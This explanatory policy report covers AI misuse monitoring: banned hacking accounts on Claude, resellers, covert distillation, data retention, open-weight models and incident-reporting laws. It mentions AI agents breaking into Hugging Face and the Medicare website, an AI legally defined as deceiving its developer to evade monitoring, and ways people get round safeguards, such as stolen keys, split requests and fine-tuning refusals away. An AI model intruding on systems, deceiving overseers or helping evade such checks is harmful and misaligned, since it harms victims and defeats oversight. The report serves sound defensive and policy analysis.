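*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user did and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

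The most common use was writing malicious software, which 560 of the accounts did. Only 54, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the user caused or could have caused. Multiplying these would have given a score of zero to anyone who built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

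The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that hackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so changing them could raise scores even if hackers' behavior stayed the same.

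The researchers chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic banned for hacking because they had enough detail to analyse, so the sample can't show how quickly the number of hackers using Claude is growing. It also contains no innocent accounts and none that Anthropic missed, so it can't show how often Anthropic's alarms are right or what share of misuse Anthropic catches.

The study is more useful for showing which signs of danger are misleading. The espionage group that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 hacking techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, and several low-risk users tried more. Software that counted suspicious techniques would therefore not have singled the group out. The group was unusual because it had Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and choose each next step as it went. Anthropic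 says it is now developing ways to detect these long automated sequences.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) suggests that the study probably understates what the most skilled attackers do, because they may choose other models to avoid being watched. The law firm also found in its own tests that the safeguards on Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, raise false alarms that interrupt routine work by legitimate security professionals.

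### Work split between several companies

Each provider sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own models. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude to write the conversations of its invented characters. A smaller model from another provider suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and another model edited the profile pictures. A company that saw only the pictures would have had little reason to suspect fraud.

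OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding malicious users who seemed to rely on several models. They don't always do this to avoid detection. One model may be cheaper, or better at making images.

The life scientists' reseller deliberately diverted sensitive biology questions to other companies' models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the work as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic would then have seen fewer alarming questions from the reseller's customers, even if they were asking as many as before.

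Providers can reduce this problem by sharing what they find with one another, as Anthropic did in the dating case, but this only helps once one of them has noticed something.

### Customers whose conversations the provider does not keep

OpenAI normally keeps records of business customers' API requests for up to 30 days so that it can look for abuse. Approved customers can have zero data retention, so that OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's replies. Automated checks still run on each request as it arrives, but OpenAI cannot go back later and read a series of requests together.

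Some attackers are harder to catch because their misuse is spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that one will get through. A spying campaign may likewise consist of many small tasks that look like ordinary office work.

The life scientists' reseller used a service with zero data retention to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts without that protection. After the bans, the scientists kept using Claude through partner companies that offered zero data retention.

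On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for customers whose data it had not previously retained. Many businesses responded by not using Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

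Anthropic later partly relaxed its retention rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without data retention until Anthropic had a new monitoring system ready. OpenAI had meanwhile promised to keep offering zero data retention, and Anthropic had warned in August that it could lose business if rivals did not adopt the same rule. A provider that monitors more closely than its competitors can therefore lose honest customers as well as dishonest ones.

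### Stolen and resold access

The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners and could go unnoticed among their normal ones. To detect the theft, a provider has to notice a change in how a customer's account is used, which is difficult without past records to compare. If the provider blocks the key, the innocent customer may lose a service that their business depends on.

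Some criminals now target AI companies to get keys. One Russian-speaking hacker stole keys for several providers' models from a single AI business, then used them to keep attacking that business and others. The hacker later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The hacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic, but every attempt to get it failed.

Other people buy access from resellers, many for ordinary reasons. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that providers block some regions where many AI researchers live, including China, and that this has created a market for unofficial access. Low prices also attract buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that resellers charge as little as a tenth of the official price, partly because they use stolen accounts. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in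 China* cites Anthropic's description of one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

A reseller's account may contain requests from many unrelated people. The account used to produce a virus research application in an hour served more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One person's suspicious questions may be mixed in with other people's homework and coding problems. A reseller can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts, so that no account contains enough of them to cause concern.

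The example of 10 million accounts assumed that each account belonged to one person. When a reseller's customers share an account, a provider may correctly identify the account as malicious and still not know who was using it. Banning the account also cuts off every other customer who shared it.

Resellers sometimes steal their customers' accounts. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly gave buyers a different model. The group's software also stole the buyers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. If someone then used a stolen account to commit crimes, a buyer who only wanted a discount could appear responsible.

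### Mass copying of a model's answers

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. It is a normal way to make a cheaper model, but providers generally forbid competitors from distilling their models. Anthropic says that between February and September 2026 it stopped covert copying by seven AI developers based in China. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba and links it to more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July.

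Copying a model by training a rival on its answers is hard to detect because the requests are often harmless, so classifiers that look for weapons or fraud don't flag them. A question about fixing software looks the same whether the person wants the software to work or wants to train a rival model on the answer.

The number of requests from each account may not stand out either. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would be light use even for one person, so the pattern becomes visible only when someone connects the accounts.

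Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to an organisation and ban them together. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, however, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers, so even a correctly identified group of accounts could carry traffic from more than one company.

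According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also showed some of their customers Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes had ties to the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Kimi to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. The request went to Anthropic, an American company, through an account in somebody else's name. If Anthropic had looked only at the account details, it would have identified the wrong user and possibly the wrong country, since most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

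Anthropic is highly confident in these attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot examine its records. If Anthropic is right, the copying also weakens later monitoring, because the company cannot see how people use a model trained on Claude's answers. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to that model either.

### The privacy objection

Most people whose conversations a provider examines have done nothing wrong. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, argues that records of conversations with AI may be among the most sensitive people ever create, and compares them to what a patient tells a doctor. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which checks these conversations for misuse, so the company accepts the main point of the privacy objection. Businesses have similar concerns. A law firm, for example, may have a duty to keep a client's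 papers from outsiders, including an AI company's staff.

One answer is to limit who can read the records and how long the company keeps them. Under Anthropic's retention rule, no employee can read a conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when software flags it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that flagged material can remain for up to two years.

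Any record a company keeps can also end up in court. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

Both companies have therefore designed systems in which software looks for patterns over time but their staff do not read the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which analyses records that the customer stores or holds the encryption keys to. If it finds a problem, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets the customer keep the records in its own cloud account and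 alerts the customer's security team.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that the provider's software still has to read the data, even if its employees can't. When the article appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit or said exactly what would count as unsafe. OpenAI has since published a technical paper on its system, but a company's description of its own design is weaker evidence than an outside inspection.

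These systems also depend on the customer being honest. If a thief is using a bank's access key, the bank's security team is probably the best group to receive the alert, because it knows what its staff were doing. If the customer is a reseller or a criminal business, the same alert warns the offender. OpenAI can still suspend a customer based on the limited signal it receives, but it can't read the conversation to check for a false alarm unless the customer agrees to share it. It can withdraw zero data retention to investigate a severe risk, but its rules require it to notify the customer in writing first.

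Businesses get the strongest privacy protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention either. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an illness on a consumer plan therefore has less protection than a hospital that sends the same details through an approved business account. Mishcon de Reya expects retention rules to put off some privacy-conscious users. Those users can run a downloaded model on their own computers instead, and so can people who want to hide a crime.

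## What can be controlled or observed once a model has been downloaded?

A provider's ban on a customer has no effect on a model that runs on the customer's own computers. Anthropic ran into this limit with Lakana 360, a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude for most of the engineering. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls.

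Lakana 360 can identify a speaker by voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the system to bypass that requirement. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, though Anthropic doesn't link any particular case to Lakana 360.

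The model that writes the dossiers runs on the premises. It is not Claude, and Anthropic does not name it. Banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the design but left the finished system running. Anthropic could see the project only because the consultant had used Claude to build it.

Russian freelancers who used Claude to develop a drone swarm also designed the drones to carry a small language model, which would decide when to attack, observe or return to base. Because the model would run on the drones themselves, no provider would see those decisions.

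### Why releasing the weights ends the provider's control

A model's weights are a computer file, and when someone runs a downloaded copy, their requests never reach the developer. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists the controls that stop working, including limits on how many requests a user can make and monitoring of what they do. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still monitor them, but a customer who objects to this can run the same file elsewhere.

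The safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove. A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and the numbers that produce those refusals are in the downloaded file. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes those numbers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed methods meant to make the safeguards harder to remove. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people could undo these methods in minutes with a few dozen examples.

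Some users weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning people adapted a model for their own purposes and damaged its safety training, often without standard tests revealing the damage. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore make it less safe without knowing.

A developer that discovers a problem with a released model can slow its spread by taking down the download page, and can draw users away from it by offering a safer model. Neither step stops existing copies from working. Licence terms also provide little control. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

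### How far behind closed models are they?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

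The research group Epoch AI has tracked the same gap since before 2026 and collects its results in *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only hacking ability.

| Date | Ability tested | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
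| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General | 93 days | Raschka |

These figures don't show a steady trend, because the tests differ. AISI found that the hacking gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. All these comparisons also leave out closed models that companies have not released.

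Downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders time to use the closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. But attackers only need a model that is good enough for the job. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases.

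A joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 also shows why a model's large capability gap behind the best models can be poor protection. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But in one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks where the attacker already has a foothold.

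Size limits who can run the strongest open-weight models. The largest have about a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, they take up about 500 gigabytes, far more memory than a home graphics card has. A model with 14 billion weights needs only about 7 gigabytes and fits easily. Most people who want to run the largest models must therefore rent machines, which gives cloud companies a chance to notice them. But a given level of capability soon becomes available on home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

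### What developers can do before release

Developers lose control of a model when they release it, so they have to act beforehand. AISI's researchers think the most useful measures are filtering what the model learns and giving auditors full access to it, though they describe their ratings of the measures as best guesses.

#### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns about it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject from scratch, which is harder than removing its refusals.

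*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from AISI, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested this by trying to put the missing knowledge back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (very roughly 225 million words). They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best protections added after training. AISI reports no significant loss of performance on other subjects.

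The researchers acknowledge that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little, but they expect finding enough good training material to be a greater obstacle. This obstacle would stop an amateur more reliably than a government laboratory with its own experts. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with a request.

Filtering training data probably works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model. Removing knowledge of hacking from a model meant to write secure software would be much harder, because programmers need to understand the flaws that hackers exploit to fix them.

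Filters also make mistakes on so much text, and may remove useful material. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported exploring filtering, but AISI notes that they have not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well it works.

#### Making models resist tampering

Other researchers try to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore harmful abilities. Some try to remove information about a subject from the model, while others add training meant to withstand an attack. In 2025, AISI found that a few dozen examples could undo existing methods, though newer ones may do better.

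It has been hard to tell how well defenses against tampering work on downloaded models, because researchers tested their own defenses against different attacks and measured success in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test and applies it to 21 versions of open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. A defense that withstands all nine could still fail against another kind, and an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying in private indefinitely.

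#### Releasing in stages

A developer can first offer a model as a hosted service and see how people use it before publishing the weights. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3, launching the hosted model on 16 July 2026 with the weights planned for release by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testers reported, among other findings, that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

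Moonshot then released the weights, as TechInformed reports. Neither testing agency had the power to make a Chinese company wait. The eleven-day delay gave defenders an early warning, but it left very little time to observe misuse, investigate it and change the model. A staged release can prevent harm only if the developer is willing to postpone or cancel the last stage.

#### Full-access audits

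Testers who only send requests to a model can find out how it behaves with its safeguards in place. They need the weights to learn what it could do if someone removed those safeguards. With the weights, they can fine-tune the model to be as harmful as possible and measure the result.

The joint test of Kimi K3 was less thorough. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the agencies ran only some of their hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 more fully after its release, when anyone could already download it, and found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of comparable American models.

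Audits are largely voluntary. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 to test its safety, while other developers released powerful models with little public evidence of testing. The American government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026).

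Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and got an answer, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked. A review can still measure what a model is able to do without safeguards, which is the information a developer needs before publishing the weights. This is a better response to the common objection that reviewing open-weight models is pointless than MacCarthy's, which is that people can sometimes remove the safeguards of closed models too.

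### What outsiders can still observe

#### Download sites

Most open-weight models pass through a few websites. The best known is Hugging Face, which had more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that such sites let outsiders track who develops models and when someone publishes an altered version. A site can also remove a model that breaks its rules.

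The site hosting a model cannot track what happens after the download. One person can copy the file for others, and someone who fine-tunes a model for crime has no reason to upload the result. A download count therefore shows how popular a model is, but not how many people run it or what they use it for.

AISI suggests marking a model's weights so that investigators could later recognise the model and modified versions of it. People can remove the marks with some effort, and the method would work best if download sites adopted it.

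#### Cloud companies

A cloud company can refuse to rent its machines to a customer it distrusts. The Russian drone developers rented a machine with graphics processors to train a model, so a hosting company had a customer record for at least part of their work. But training a model to recognise objects in video is a common commercial task, and a customer check would have helped only if the developers had given their real names or the company had asked what the work was for.

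In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would have missed most misuse of downloaded models, because someone else has already trained them. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and it looks much like other work done on cloud servers.

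A customer can also use a hosting company in a country without such rules, or buy its own machines. Mali's intelligence service, for example, did not need a cloud company to run Lakana 360.

#### Chip location checks

The chips that run large models could help prove their own location. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a digital signature that no other chip can produce. The server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be.

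Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. Because the signal made a round trip and can't travel faster than light, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China but not Malaysia or much of Indonesia. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may have been busy.

American lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act in 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips, mainly to catch smuggling. A location check cannot show which model a chip is running or who is using it, and it would not cover the older chips and home computers that can run smaller models.

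#### Internet scans

Some people who run downloaded models leave them open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but owners can change a setting so that anyone can connect.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which scans the internet, searched for these open servers for 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026), which covered the study in January, puts China's share at a little over 30%, ahead of the United States, Germany and France.

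The total number of servers is much larger than the number running at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate study, identified only 10,600 servers with high confidence. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between their counts does not measure growth.

Nearly half of the 175,108 servers advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or connect to other systems. An attacker who finds one can use it for free, and the attack will appear to come from the address of the owner, who has unintentionally deployed an unmonitored system. If that address is a home connection in another country, the investigation may begin with the wrong people.

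The scan found little direct evidence of misuse because it recorded how people had set up their servers, not what they asked the models to do. It identified 201 servers, about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. This count is a minimum because many servers do not reveal their instructions, but some of the 201 may belong to hobbyists or researchers.

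SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and concluded that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous. But the owner of a server with no network label may still be traceable. Even when a server is known to use a particular telephone company's network, police would still need the company's records to identify the household.

Most of the servers are also unlike the machines that governments worry about most. Models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size, far smaller than Kimi K3. A scan finds only servers that people have left reachable from the internet. It misses anyone who keeps Ollama's default settings, uses another program or disconnects the computer from the internet.

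#### Traces left with the victim

Investigators sometimes find signs of AI in the code or files that an attacker leaves behind. Google identified an AI-developed attack this way, and investigators worked out which models many copies of the hacking program ARTEX were using. This is the only one of the five methods that starts from a victim, so it can catch misuse that nobody was looking for.

Identifying the open-weight model used in an attack rarely leads investigators to the user. De Gregorio explains that a person running such a model can switch off any watermark, and that no outside company keeps a record of the session. Even if investigators establish that an attack used DeepSeek's model, anyone in the world could have downloaded it. With a closed model, they could ask the provider which account was used.

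| Method | What outsiders can see | What they miss | In law or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Who publishes models and altered versions | Private copies, private changes and all use | In practice |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents machines, and how many | The purpose of the work; foreign hosts; privately owned machines | Companies keep billing records; US identity rule proposed in 2024 |
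| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | The model, the user and the purpose | US law proposed in 2025 |
| Internet scans | Servers left open, their models and settings | Closed or offline servers, and what people ask | In practice, by private researchers |
| Traces at victims | Signs of AI, and sometimes which model | Attackers who clean up; usually the user's identity | In practice, case by case |

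Combining the methods would help, for instance if a scan found an open server at an address that also appeared in an attack. But someone would have to pool the evidence. None of the methods would reliably have revealed Lakana 360.

### Are the benefits worth the loss of control?

The lack of oversight that worries governments is also useful to honest users. AISI warns about the risks but notes that people can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights.

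#### Competition and poorer countries

Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did less well, so these aren't prices for equal products. Still, the low price attracts criminals as much as anyone else.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks for which businesses pay Anthropic. This competition puts downward pressure on prices, even for customers who stay with a closed model. Developers also benefit from releasing weights. Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing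 the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines.

For people in poorer countries, a free model may be the only affordable one, and they don't have to wait for a provider to offer its service there. Özcan and colleagues cite a report by the code-sharing site GitHub that found a surge in contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America and linked it indirectly to open AI tools. They acknowledge that direct studies of the economic benefits are scarce. CSET adds that many people lack the computers and data to make full use of open-weight models. This is a bigger obstacle with the largest models than with small ones.

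#### Attack and defence

Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal gang can.

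Both have a point, and the answer probably depends on the victim. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could start using a new model during an emergency. A small hospital has the same legal right to download it but may have nobody who knows how to use it.

#### Opening models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how open each model should be by testing how dangerous it is. Anyone could still download most models. For a model above an agreed danger level, developers would give the weights only to researchers whose identity and security they had checked, as some medical databases do with patients' data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, where they work with the model but can't take the weights away. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

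De Gregorio would narrow the restrictions further, applying them to particular dangerous abilities rather than whole models. That would preserve more of the benefits, but De Gregorio accepts that it is technically difficult. A model is stored as a file of numbers, and a developer cannot simply delete the ones that let it write attack software.

Tiers fail if one careless recipient shares the weights, which is an argument for the sandbox. They also depend on other developers following the same rules. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company thought might be risky enough to need special precautions, with DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on general tests in July 2025 and was free to download. They concede that general tests don't measure danger, so R1 may not have been equally risky. If it was, Anthropic's caution did little to keep that ability from people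 who would misuse it.

#### How far a national ban can reach

Some governments might go further and ban a model that fails a safety test. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, because people abroad would download the file anyway. MacCarthy replies that bad actors would still have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model with a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can cover those services. A ban would push the model into the hidden markets where criminals trade stolen cards, making it harder to find and less attractive to ordinary users.

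MacCarthy is right that a law can be worthwhile even if some people break it. A ban would be most effective soon after release, and against the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them at home. It would be much less effective against a small model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

A ban would also restrict defenders. If the United States had banned GLM-5.2 because of its hacking ability, Hugging Face, an American company, could not lawfully have used the model to defend itself.

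MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach hosts, developers and users in other countries, and wants the United States to agree on common rules with China. The United States could also make safety testing a condition of selling to American customers. That would matter to a company like Moonshot, which has a business to protect, but not to a gang with a saved copy of the model, or to Mali's intelligence service, which answers to the only government with authority over its machines.

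## What must be reported, and when should other countries be warned?

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that one of its agents had entered the Medicare website. A few governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents by a deadline, which should shorten such delays. But under each of these laws, companies report to a domestic authority, and none of the laws requires that authority to warn other governments.

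### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act contains two main reporting duties. One applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in healthcare and hiring. The other applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which could cause harm on a very large scale. Both require providers to report a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail for general-purpose models.

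California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation that went into training them. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
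- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. The table compares these laws with the main Asian rules.

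| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | A serious incident | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | A serious incident | No faster than for high-risk systems, except after serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary |
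| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial companies | An AI incident that could threaten the wider system, even before it happens | "Immediately" | Voluntary |
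| India, online intermediary rules | Online platforms | Material involving an offence that another law already makes reportable | None | In force |
| Japan, government procurement guideline | Public bodies and their suppliers | An AI incident in government | No fixed period | Guidance |

The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which adds that the law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits might find incidents that a company had failed to report.

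The reports go to different agencies. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that EU reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and those on general-purpose models to the European AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. A 2026 amendment sends some providers' reports directly to the AI Office, which should help a little. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them.

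Reporting rules would probably not have covered the Medicare case. The agent injured nobody, so only California's clause on deception could apply, and OpenAI has not described the agent as deceiving its developer. Australia had no binding rule requiring AI providers to report.

### Reporting duties in the rest of the world

According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. But Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents. Their sample covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, India and Japan. It excludes the United States and China, so American laws can't explain the difference.

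The two studies disagree mostly because they count different things. Schwab and colleagues read laws, guidance, national strategies and draft bills, and recorded each provision separately, including recommendations and plans as well as legal duties.

Nine of the 27 provisions concern the companies that build models. Five of those are in EU law or guidance, two are in a Brazilian bill that has not passed, and the other two, one British and one Australian, are not binding. Another eight concern public authorities, and six of these only propose or promise a reporting system that doesn't operate yet. The remaining ten concern others, such as financial firms and online platforms. At the end of July 2026, only three of the 27 provisions were in force and binding on providers, all of them in EU law.

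The studies therefore agree on the main point, but Mengesha and colleagues slightly overstate it. Brazil's judiciary has an AI-specific duty to report, within 72 hours, harmful events involving its own use of generative AI, although it applies only to the courts.

South Korea's general AI law places binding duties on providers but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting rule is in the financial guidelines, so a Korean bank has more guidance on reporting an AI failure than the company that built the model. A draft rule for the most powerful models was out for consultation in the summer of 2026 and may close part of this gap.

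India has five relevant provisions, more than anywhere else outside the EU, but none applies to AI providers. Its cybersecurity agency requires certain attacks, now including AI-assisted ones, to be reported within six hours. Singapore's framework for generative AI describes an incident reporting system that is not yet running.

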